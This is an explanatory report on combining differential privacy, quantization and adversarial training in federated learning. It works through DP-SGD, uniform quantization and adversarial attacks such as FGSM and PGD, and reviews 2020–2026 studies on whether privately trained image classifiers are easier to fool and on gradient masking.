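# Differential privacy, quantization and adversarial training in federated learning: does robustness survive the combination?

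## What do the three mechanisms do, and what would it mean for robustness to survive?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders, such as phones, banks or hospitals. Each holder, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the clients' changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method's name and its standard algorithm. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri assistant among its deployments.

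Engineers often add other mechanisms to federated learning. Differential privacy adds noise to the training gradients to limit what the model can reveal about its training data. Quantization rounds numbers so that they can be stored or sent with fewer bits, which makes the model or its updates smaller. Adversarial training changes the training inputs to prepare the model for inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to fool it. All three disturb the same computation. Whether the robustness gained from adversarial training survives the noise and rounding has to be tested by experiment, and the results are hard to interpret without exact definitions.

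### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss rises. Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. Federated averaging spreads this work over the clients in rounds:

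1. The server picks a random share of the clients and sends each of them the current weights.
2. Each chosen client makes one or more passes over its own data, updating its copy of the weights after every batch.
3. Each client sends its new weights to the server or, equivalently, the difference from the old ones.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more say to clients with more data, and starts the next round from the average.

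If client k holds nₖ examples and arrives at weights wₖ, and the averaged clients hold n examples in total, step 4 is

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Suppose one client has 600 examples and computes a value of 2.0 for some weight, while another has 200 and computes 1.0. The server sets that weight to 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.75.

Averaging two networks weight by weight can produce a useless one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images each. The average performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging benefits from this because it starts every client from the same weights each round. Uneven data work against it, because a phone's photos or a hospital's scans are not a random sample of everyone's,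 so the loss that one client minimizes may be a poor approximation of the loss over all the data.

Model updates can reveal private information even when the raw data stays on the user's device. McMahan and colleagues noted that, for a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Communication is also a constraint. They assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, which is a reason to want smaller updates.

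The three mechanisms act at different points in this loop. Adversarial training happens in step 2, where each client alters its own inputs to fool its current copy of the model and then trains on the altered versions. Differential privacy can act in step 2, where each client clips and noises its gradients before anything leaves the device, or in step 4, where the server limits the length of each client's whole update and adds noise to the combined result. The second option requires clients to trust the server with their exact updates. Quantization can act in step 3, where clients round their updates to save bandwidth, or after the last round, when the finished model is rounded to fit a small device. Rounding only the updates does not shrink the final model. *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?* (Usynin, Klause and colleagues, 2022) combines all three mechanisms in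 a federation of two clients, using DP-SGD and adversarial images during training and 8-bit rounding of the finished model.

### What differential privacy promises

Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, for example a set of trained weights. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

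Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Someone who sees the output therefore can't easily tell whether any particular record was in the data. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output does not depend on the data. At ε = 1, the presence of one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from δ; at ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report that ε is usually set below 1 for simple database statistics and at up to 10 for deep learning, and they argue that even a weak finite guarantee is worth having. The second number, δ, is an allowance for failure. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because in the worst case an attacker identifies each record with probability δ.

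What the guarantee protects depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one training example, the guarantee hides whether a particular scan was in a hospital's data. If it is everything one client holds, the guarantee hides whether the hospital took part at all. Client-level protection is much stronger, and deriving it from an example-level guarantee can leave very little privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case in which each user contributes at most 20 examples and training satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. The implied guarantee per user is ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is almost no protection. Clipping whole client updates and adding noise to them directly is usually better. McMahan and others showed that this is feasible in federated learning with an acceptable loss of accuracy, according to *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient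 Encoding and Denoising* (2020).

Two papers that both report ε = 3 may therefore offer different guarantees. Even for the same unit, the guarantee is about twice as strong if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record rather than by adding or removing one. NIST, the US standards agency, issued guidelines in 2025 for evaluating such guarantees because the lack of standards had made vendors' promises hard to judge.

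Processing the output of a differentially private algorithm cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, provided the processing does not use the private data again. Rounding the weights of a privately trained model therefore preserves the guarantee. Running private records through the model to choose the rounding range would cause further privacy loss, and Usynin and colleagues used a public validation set for that step.

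### DP-SGD, worked once

The standard way to train a network under this definition is DP-SGD, from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. At each step the algorithm draws a random group of m examples and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of them. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and takes an ordinary training step with learning rate η:

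- Clip: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C)
- Add noise: g̃ = (1/m) · (Σᵢ ḡᵢ + noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate)
- Update: w ← w − η · g̃

If a network has two weights and an example's gradient is (3, 4), the gradient's length is √(9 + 16) = 5. With C = 1, the algorithm divides the gradient by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and passes unchanged. With σ = 1, the noise might be (0.5, −1.1). If the first example were alone in its group, the noisy gradient would be (1.1, −0.3), and the second weight would move the wrong way. If the group held 100 examples, all with the clipped gradient (0.6, 0.8), the same noise would give (60.5, 78.9) / 100, or about (0.61, 0.79), so it would barely change the step. Real gradients point in different directions, and clipping shortens the longest ones most, so it can also change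 the direction of the average.

Clipping makes the privacy proof possible because it prevents any single example from moving the sum by more than C, and noise proportional to C hides a shift of that size. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting procedure tracks the total. Abadi and colleagues introduced a procedure that gives a much tighter bound than earlier theorems. For 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, where the best previous general bound gives 9.34. Both values describe the same model and training, so the difference comes entirely from the improved proof.

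DP-SGD also restricts the design of the network. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, lets one example affect the gradients of the others, so Usynin and colleagues replaced it with group normalization. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes results as highly sensitive to C, σ, the learning rate, the batch size and the activation function. A finding about private models trained with one combination of these settings may not hold for another.

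### Rounding to b bits

Ordinary training stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Uniform quantization replaces it with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With b bits the grid has 2ᵇ points, and if it runs from r_min to r_max, the spacing is

s = (r_max − r_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The stored integer is q = round(x / s) + z, limited to the range 0 to 2ᵇ − 1, and it represents the value s · (q − z). The integer z, called the zero-point, puts zero on the grid. For weights between about −1 and 1, 8 bits give a spacing of 2/255, roughly 0.008, and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.298. With 4 bits the spacing is 2/15, roughly 0.13, and the same weight becomes 0.267.

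Quantization rounds each value within its range by at most half a step. Values outside the range are moved to its nearest edge, which causes a second kind of error. Widening the range avoids this error but makes the steps larger, so one outlying weight can reduce the precision of all the others. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes this trade-off and notes that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

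Post-training quantization rounds the values in a finished model. It needs little or no data, and any data it does use serves mainly to find the range of the activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each input. According to Nagel and colleagues, it usually brings an 8-bit model close to full-precision accuracy. In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) found that it worked well enough for large networks but significantly reduced the accuracy of small ones. One reason they gave was that the weights feeding different output channels of a layer can differ in range by more than a hundredfold.

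Their remedy was quantization-aware training. The forward pass uses rounded weights and activations, as the deployed model will, while the training program keeps the unrounded weights in floating point so that small updates can accumulate. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero and no gradient gets through in the backward pass. The usual fix, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) reports that such retraining can take up to several hundred passes over the data when the bit width is low. Usynin and colleagues chose post-training quantization as the more practical option, so their results do not cover quantization-aware training.

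### Attacks on inputs, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For images, the usual limit is a maximum change γ per pixel, often written as a fraction of the 0-to-255 brightness scale. At γ = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 may move anywhere from 92 to 108. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the many inputs a network adds up. If a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size a, changing every input by γ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by γ · a · n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so γ = 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96 times the average weight size.

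Their attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes one such step. It asks for the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, whose correct label is y, and keeps only the signs:

x′ = x + γ · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the idea with smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than γ from its original value back to that limit. With the default settings in Usynin and colleagues' tests (γ = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps), a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, leaving six in which it can move back if the gradient changes sign.

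Adversarial training uses these attacks as a source of training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as two nested problems:

minimize over w the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖u‖∞ ≤ γ of L(w, x + u, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the worst permitted change u to each input, where ‖u‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The outer problem is to find weights that perform well despite these changes. For each batch, PGD approximately solves the inner problem against the current model, and gradient descent then updates the weights on the altered inputs. Each training step therefore requires several extra passes through the network.

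PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient attacks will not do much better. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images, which makes it harder to keep the model small.

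Training on randomly perturbed images protects a network much less than training on real attacks. On handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM for an ordinary network and 17.9% after adversarial training. Networks trained on images with random noise had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under the same attack. Random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push the network's output in the same direction. DP-SGD adds its noise to the gradients of the weights, not to the images, so the comparison is indirect, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of training noise brings robustness.

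### Three attackers

A white-box attacker can read the target model's weights and compute its gradients, so FGSM and PGD apply directly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) justify assuming this much access as a test against the worst case. The assumption is more realistic in federated learning than elsewhere because every participating client receives the global model. Li and colleagues regard access to some version of the model, possibly an outdated one, as the most general setting.

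A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. This works because different networks trained on similar data tend to err on the same altered inputs, but it usually works less well than a white-box attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. Success also depends on which model the examples are built on. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, examples built on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and examples built on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Usynin and colleagues' transfer attacker had the model from the federation and targeted another model with the same architecture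 but different weights.

A train-time attacker corrupts training by taking part in it. Such a client can poison its data, for instance by swapping labels, or tamper directly with its update, for instance by reversing the sign. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues used the term, defends against inputs altered when the model is in use. Its success against those inputs is not evidence that it protects a round of averaging from corrupted updates. In Usynin and colleagues' study, the train-time attacker was one of the two clients and controlled between 10% and 40% of the training data.

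### Measuring robustness, and being fooled by the measurement

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when a given attack may change each input by up to γ. Certified accuracy is the share for which the model is right and a proof rules out any successful change within a stated distance. Randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input, can provide such proofs. For the same model and the same distance, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified and robust figures, since a proof may not cover every safe input and an attack may not find every change that would have worked. This comparison requires measuring distance the same way in both figures, but smoothing usually certifies the overall length of the change, while PGD tests usually limit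 the change to each pixel.

Robust accuracy is reliable only if the attack used to measure it is reliable. Under gradient masking, the model's gradients mislead attacks, so PGD can fail even though successful adversarial changes exist. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) describes three causes: gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on randomness at test time, and gradients too small or too large to use. Rounding falls under the first because it is a step function, with zero gradient almost everywhere. DP-SGD can also cause masking at some settings, as can adversarial training. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that networks trained against one-step FGSM appeared more robust to white-box attacks than to black-box attacks, although white-box attacks should be stronger because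 they have access to the model.

That reversal is one of several warning signs that Boenisch and colleagues collect from earlier work. When gradients are reliable, many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, and white-box attacks beat both transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients. More steps or a larger γ should raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on γ should always succeed. If a model breaks any of these rules, its apparent robustness is suspect. Attackers can also adapt to a rounded model by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients, the same technique that makes quantization-aware training possible. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team designed such adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them.

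### What "survives" will mean

Robustness survives if a model that combines all three mechanisms has close to the same robust accuracy, at the same γ, as a model trained with adversarial training alone in the same federation, with the same network and data. The combined model must also keep its privacy guarantee and size reduction. Robust accuracy has to be measured with an iterated, white-box attack adapted to the rounding, and with a transfer attack to check for gradient masking. The privacy guarantee has to hold at its stated ε and δ for a stated unit, either an example or a client. The size reduction has to account for any enlargement of the network, since one enlarged fourfold to regain its robustness and then cut from 32 bits to 8 saves no memory. There is no agreed threshold for "close". A gap of two or three percentage points qualifies and a gap of twenty does not, but for gaps in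 between, reporting the size is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

Robust accuracy has to be read alongside clean accuracy. A model that gives every image the same label never changes its answer under attack, but on ten equally common classes its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. The drop from clean to robust accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. A model that falls from 90% to 50% loses 40 points and one that falls from 45% to 40% loses only 5, yet the first is still right more often under attack. Private training often lowers clean accuracy, so this problem can affect the comparisons in this report.

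Robustness to a train-time attacker has to be measured differently, because the attacker has already damaged the weights when testing starts. The relevant comparison is between the model a federation trains with a hostile client and the model the same federation trains when every client is honest.

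## Are models trained with DP-SGD easier to fool?

Between 2020 and 2022, three teams ran the same kinds of attack on networks trained with DP-SGD and on ordinary networks, and reached conflicting conclusions. Most of the private networks were easier to fool. But the clipping limit C and the learning rate, neither of which affects the privacy guarantee, sometimes affected robustness more than whether the training was private. All the experiments used pooled data rather than a federation. The comparisons below leave out adversarial training, so they measure the robustness a network has by default.

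### The first measurements

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, a benchmark of 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits. They trained it once with ordinary gradient descent and once with DP-SGD at σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The table gives the accuracy of both networks on the test images. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so γ = 0.1 is about 25/255.

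| Test | Ordinary network | Private network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| PGD, 40 steps, γ = 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps, γ = 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps, γ = 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At γ = 0.1 the gap is almost 20 points. The private network's lower clean accuracy explains little of it, since the ordinary network kept about 81% of its correct answers under attack and the private one about 63%. At the two larger values of γ, both networks misclassified nearly every input, so the narrow gaps there are weak evidence about the effect of privacy. One-step FGSM attacks produced similar results, with a gap of up to 15.4 points.

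Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated how far each test image lay from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. They treated the network as linear close to the image. If f_y is its score for the correct class and f_k its score for another class, the smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary between them is about

|f_y − f_k| / ‖∇ₓf_y − ∇ₓf_k‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. If the correct class leads by 2, and a change of 0.01 in every pixel can close 0.2 of that lead, the distance is 0.1. The average distance was 0.154 for the ordinary network and 0.131 for the private one, a drop of 15%. The private network's loss also curved far more sharply around the test images, by a factor of about 100 in the most curved direction, and earlier research had linked high curvature to low robustness.

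These measurements all rely on the network's gradients, which can mislead. A further test used no gradients. It measured accuracy on MNIST-C, a version of the test set with 31 common kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and rotation, none chosen by an attacker to suit the network. Average accuracy was 90.7% for the ordinary network and 74.7% for the private one. On brightened images, the ordinary network scored 96.7% and the private one 27.6%, and the gaps for fog and frost were nearly as large. Random speckles made hardly any difference. Gradient masking cannot explain these results, although resisting fog is different from resisting an attacker.

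There was less evidence from colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 network had new last layers, and the rest came from a network pretrained on a related dataset. Its clean accuracy was 81.3% without privacy and 70.1% with it. Tursynbek and colleagues thought this difference was too large for a useful comparison under attack, so they reported only boundary distances and curvature. The distances were about 11% shorter in the private network. The absolute values cannot be right as labelled, because the average overall length of the change (0.178) is smaller than the average largest change to one pixel (0.268).

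Both clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, seemed to reduce robustness. With C fixed at 1, raising σ from 0.7 to 1.5 lowered average accuracy on the corrupted digits from 77.4% to 73.5%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. More noise also widened the gap under FGSM. The effect of C is harder to isolate because C sets both the clipping limit and the size of the noise, σC. When Tursynbek and colleagues raised C and let the noise grow with it, robustness usually fell. When they held the noise constant, tightening the clipping limit reduced robustness. A larger C therefore clips less but adds more noise, and in these experiments the harm from the added noise usually outweighed the benefit of gentler clipping.

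The exception was at C = 3 and above, where accuracy levelled off under large FGSM attacks, and the plateau rose as C grew. Tursynbek and colleagues took this as a setting in which privacy and robustness support each other, and suggested that noisy gradients help training escape poor solutions. They saw the effect only under FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient.

### Gradient masking at high noise

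In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with a wider set of attacks. They trained a version of LeNet and a small convolutional network of their own design, varying σ from 0 to 3 and C from 1 to 10 while keeping the learning rate at 0.05. For each network, they attacked 1,000 test images that it classified correctly, so that lower clean accuracy alone could not raise an attack's success rate.

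The plateau reappeared on the custom network, this time under PGD. With C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the attack at γ = 0.3 stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100% success. On LeNet there was no plateau, and PGD fooled every private version more often than the ordinary one.

A plateau can mean that no harmful change exists within the limit, or that the gradients do not lead the attack to one. The boundary attack can distinguish the two because it uses only the network's predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Boenisch and colleagues ran it for 25,000 steps and counted how often it ended within a given overall distance of the original. The figures below are the attacker's success rates, so higher means less robust.

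| Training | LeNet, distance 1 | LeNet, distance 2 | Custom, distance 1 | Custom, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Clipping only, C = 1 | 38.0% | 71.3% | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| Clipping only, C = 10 | 41.2% | 77.9% | 17.0% | 71.7% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
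| σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

On the custom network, the two settings that had looked robust under PGD were the easiest to fool with the boundary attack. PGD had missed changes that could fool them. The distances in the two attacks are not directly comparable, but the boundary attack did not succeed because it was allowed larger changes. PGD could change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.3, which allows a change with an overall length of 8.4.

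The table also shows that the damage came mainly from large noise. Clipping at C = 10 without noise left the custom network about as robust as ordinary training did. Adding noise at σ = 3 gives a noise scale σC of 30, compared with 1.3 at σ = 1.3 and C = 1. At C = 1, privacy had a small effect, and its direction varied with the attack. The boundary attack succeeded more often against private networks within distance 1 but less often within distance 2. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD decreases robustness. Their results support this strongly for C = 10 but only weakly for C = 1.

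A third attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that fools the network, with no upper limit on its size. On LeNet, it needed an overall change of 1.21 after ordinary training, 1.06 with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and 0.15 with σ = 3 and C = 10. On the custom network, C = 1 with the same σ made the attack harder, raising the required change from 1.20 to 1.37, while C = 10 cut it to 0.45.

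The networks' gradients may explain why PGD failed. In the first fully connected layer, they ranged from −10 to 10 after ordinary training and from −200 to 200 in the private versions of the custom network. More of the private networks' gradients were also exactly zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow.

Boenisch and colleagues then chose settings to produce masking. They trained three versions of the custom network with σ = 2, C between 5 and 7, and 20 to 50 passes over the data. Most of the gradients became zero and the rest became extremely large. These models performed as follows on the seven signs of usable gradients that Boenisch and colleagues had collected.

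| Sign of usable gradients | Result for the three masked models |
|---|---|
| Attacks with many steps beat one-step attacks | No comparison reported |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | Violated: the boundary attack did as well as PGD or better |
| Attacks that use gradients beat those that do not | Violated, on the same evidence |
| An attack without a size limit always succeeds | Met, although some altered images were entirely black |
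| More steps raise the success rate | Violated after a plateau |
| A larger size limit raises the success rate | Violated after a plateau |
| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks from a similar model | Doubtful: adversarial examples transferred unusually well among the models |

The fourth row shows why passing one test does not establish that a model is robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled all three models on every image, but it needed changes of 1.34 to 1.82, larger than the ordinary network required. That attack alone would make the masked models look more robust. But the boundary attack fooled them on 81% to 95% of images within distance 1, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

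Transfer attacks supported the same diagnosis. Boenisch and colleagues built adversarial examples on each version of the custom network and tried them on the others. Examples from the ordinary network fooled private networks more often than examples from private networks fooled the ordinary one. Examples from private networks with C = 1 or 3 worked even better against other private networks, so an attacker who wants to fool a private model does well to build the attack on another private model. Examples built on networks with high C transferred poorly, and examples from other networks easily fooled the high-C networks, as one would expect if their gradients were misleading. The pattern held for PGD examples with a fixed perturbation size, so the smaller perturbations that the Carlini–Wagner attack produced on private networks do not fully explain it.

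Later surveys have largely accepted this account, with some errors in the details. *SoK* (2023), a survey of unintended interactions between defences, lists private models as easier to fool and attributes their apparent robustness to gradient masking. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) mistakenly reports that DP-SGD raised the success of membership inference, an attack that tests whether a record was in the training data, from 19% to 95%. Those figures are for the boundary attack, and the 95% belongs to one of the three models whose gradients Boenisch and colleagues had deliberately masked.

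### Changing robustness without changing the guarantee

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that the earlier results reflected poor choices of C and the learning rate, not an effect of privacy itself. Neither setting is used to calculate ε and δ. The noise is proportional to C, so it hides a single example equally well at C = 1 and C = 10, and the learning rate only rescales a gradient that is already private.

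An audit in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) supports this premise. It plants known examples in the training data and estimates how much a single training run reveals about them. For a model with a claimed ε of 8, the estimated lower bound was 6.679 at C = 1 and 6.678 at C = 10, and changing the learning rate had no substantial effect. However, the guarantee covers a single run with settings fixed in advance. Trying many settings on private data and keeping the best uses additional privacy budget.

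Bu and Zhang's main experiment started from SimCLRv2, a network others had pretrained without labels on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. On top of it they trained a classifier for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The next table compares its accuracy with that of the same classifier trained without privacy, both on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD at γ = 2/255. Only private training rescaled every gradient to length 1, so the same learning rate can produce steps of different sizes in the two methods.

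| Private: learning rate | Clean | Robust | Ordinary: learning rate | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4% | 75.5% | 1/32 | 94.2% | 79.3% |
| 1/128 | 87.3% | 78.9% | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% | 1/8 | 94.4% | 74.2% |
| 1/32 | 90.8% | 81.0% | 1/4 | 94.5% | 66.2% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% | 1 | 94.4% | 46.0% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% | 2 | 94.2% | 41.8% |
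| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% | 4 | 93.8% | 45.2% |

As the learning rate increases from 1/64, the private model's clean accuracy rises by only three points, while its robust accuracy falls from 81% to 27%. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the least robust model in the column. The effect is not specific to private training, since ordinary training is also sensitive to the learning rate. When both models use their most robust setting, the private model is about 1.5 points more accurate at this attack size and about five points less accurate on clean images.

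The settings interact in a simple way. If C is so small that every gradient exceeds it, clipping gives all of them length C, and the DP-SGD update becomes

w ← w − (ηC/m) · (Σᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate)

Only the product ηC matters in this case, so a tenfold increase in C has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the learning rate. Consistent with this, when Bu and Zhang varied both settings, the combinations with high robust accuracy lay along a diagonal. A small move off the diagonal could destroy robustness while barely changing clean accuracy. The earlier teams had raised C with the learning rate fixed, so each step also added more noise to the weights. Some of the damage they measured at high C might have disappeared at a lower learning rate, but neither team tried one.

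The private model did clearly better at larger attack sizes. In the next table, "robust settings" did best in a search at γ = 2/255, and "accurate settings" are the ones earlier researchers had chosen for clean accuracy. None of these models had adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | γ = 2/255 | γ = 4/255 | γ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2, robust settings | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
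| Ordinary, robust settings | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Private, ε = 2, accurate settings | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private, ε = 8, accurate settings | 93.6% | 68.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, accurate settings | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 0.0% |

The two private models at ε = 2 have the same guarantee and similar clean accuracy, yet one classifies 69% of images correctly at 4/255 and the other almost none. This is strong evidence that a privacy guarantee does not determine a model's robustness. The results also confirm the earlier warnings for developers who tune for accuracy and need strong privacy. When Bu and Zhang searched separately for the most accurate version of each model, the private models scored 1.6%, 5.3% and 4.3% at 4/255 for ε = 2, 4 and 8, against 12.0% for the non-private one.

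The appendix probably misprints the settings for the best private model, so anyone repeating the work should check them. It lists a learning rate of 4 and C = 0.0625, whose product is 1/4. In the learning-rate sweep, that product gave a robust accuracy of only 58% at 2/255. For a companion experiment at the same ε, the appendix lists a learning rate of 0.0625 and C = 0.25. Their product is 1/64, which gave 81% in the sweep.

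### Does the advantage extend beyond the last layer?

The striking CIFAR-10 results come from training only the last, linear layer of the network. The pretrained layers, which turn pixels into features, were frozen and identical in the private and ordinary models. The experiment therefore shows that DP-SGD can combine existing features robustly, but not that it learns robust features. Bu and Zhang's accompanying theorems also concern linear classifiers.

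They did train whole networks, an 11-million-parameter ResNet18 and a 6-million-parameter vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. The task was to recognize whether a person was smiling in CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. At γ = 2/255, the private ResNets classified between 0.5% and 1.3% of images correctly, and the ordinary one 1.2%. The private transformers classified 1.4% to 10.4% correctly, and the ordinary one 0.1%. At 4/255, every model was at or near zero. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if both answers were equally common, so the attacker had almost complete control over the models' answers.

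The private models were nearly as robust as the ordinary ones, as Bu and Zhang say, but only because both failed. Bu and Zhang had not searched carefully for robust settings in this experiment, so better ones may exist. Under a weaker attack, with an overall length of 0.25, the ordinary ResNet classified 66.9% of images correctly, and the private versions between 47.0% and 57.4%. Some of that gap reflects the private versions' lower accuracy on clean images, but even the one at ε = 8 kept only 65% of its correct answers, compared with 73% for the ordinary network.

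The results for small convolutional networks trained in full support Bu and Zhang's view more strongly. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images, the non-private network had a robust accuracy of 47.2% at 8/255. The private networks reached 54.6% at ε = 2 and 60.5% at ε = 8, although their clean accuracy was three to four points lower. On MNIST at 16/255, the private network was less robust than the non-private one at ε = 2 (77.7% against 82.1%) but more robust at ε = 8 (85.8%). These networks used settings chosen for clean accuracy, so tuning for robustness does not explain the private models' advantage.

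Gradient masking is a less likely explanation here than in the MNIST experiments of 2020 and 2021, but Bu and Zhang did not rule it out. The robust private model on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 kept an accuracy of 69.7% under one-step FGSM and 68.9% under PGD, so taking more steps helped the attacker. Accuracy fell to 1.2%, with no plateau, when the perturbation limit was raised to 16/255. The listed PGD step size of 0.1 is more than six times the limit of 4/255, which could weaken the attack, but APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, gave the same result.

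On Fashion-MNIST, a stronger attack widened the private network's lead. At 4/255, replacing PGD with APGD lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 64.4% to 53.4%, but lowered the private network's accuracy at ε = 2 only from 69.7% to 67.1%. However, all of these attacks use gradients, and Bu and Zhang report no boundary attack, the test that had revealed the plateau on the custom MNIST network.

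Most of Bu and Zhang's evidence, including every result above, comes from models trained on unaltered images. They ran only some adversarial training, so *Augment then Smooth* (2023) can mislead when it describes their work as a study of adversarial training with DP-SGD.

### Evidence from 2026

The most direct new work supports the earlier warnings. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, trained a small network on 450 synthetic examples and varied the amount of DP-SGD noise. Under PGD, the loss rose with the noise for some groups of examples but not all. Most of the paper is a theoretical analysis of why this should happen.

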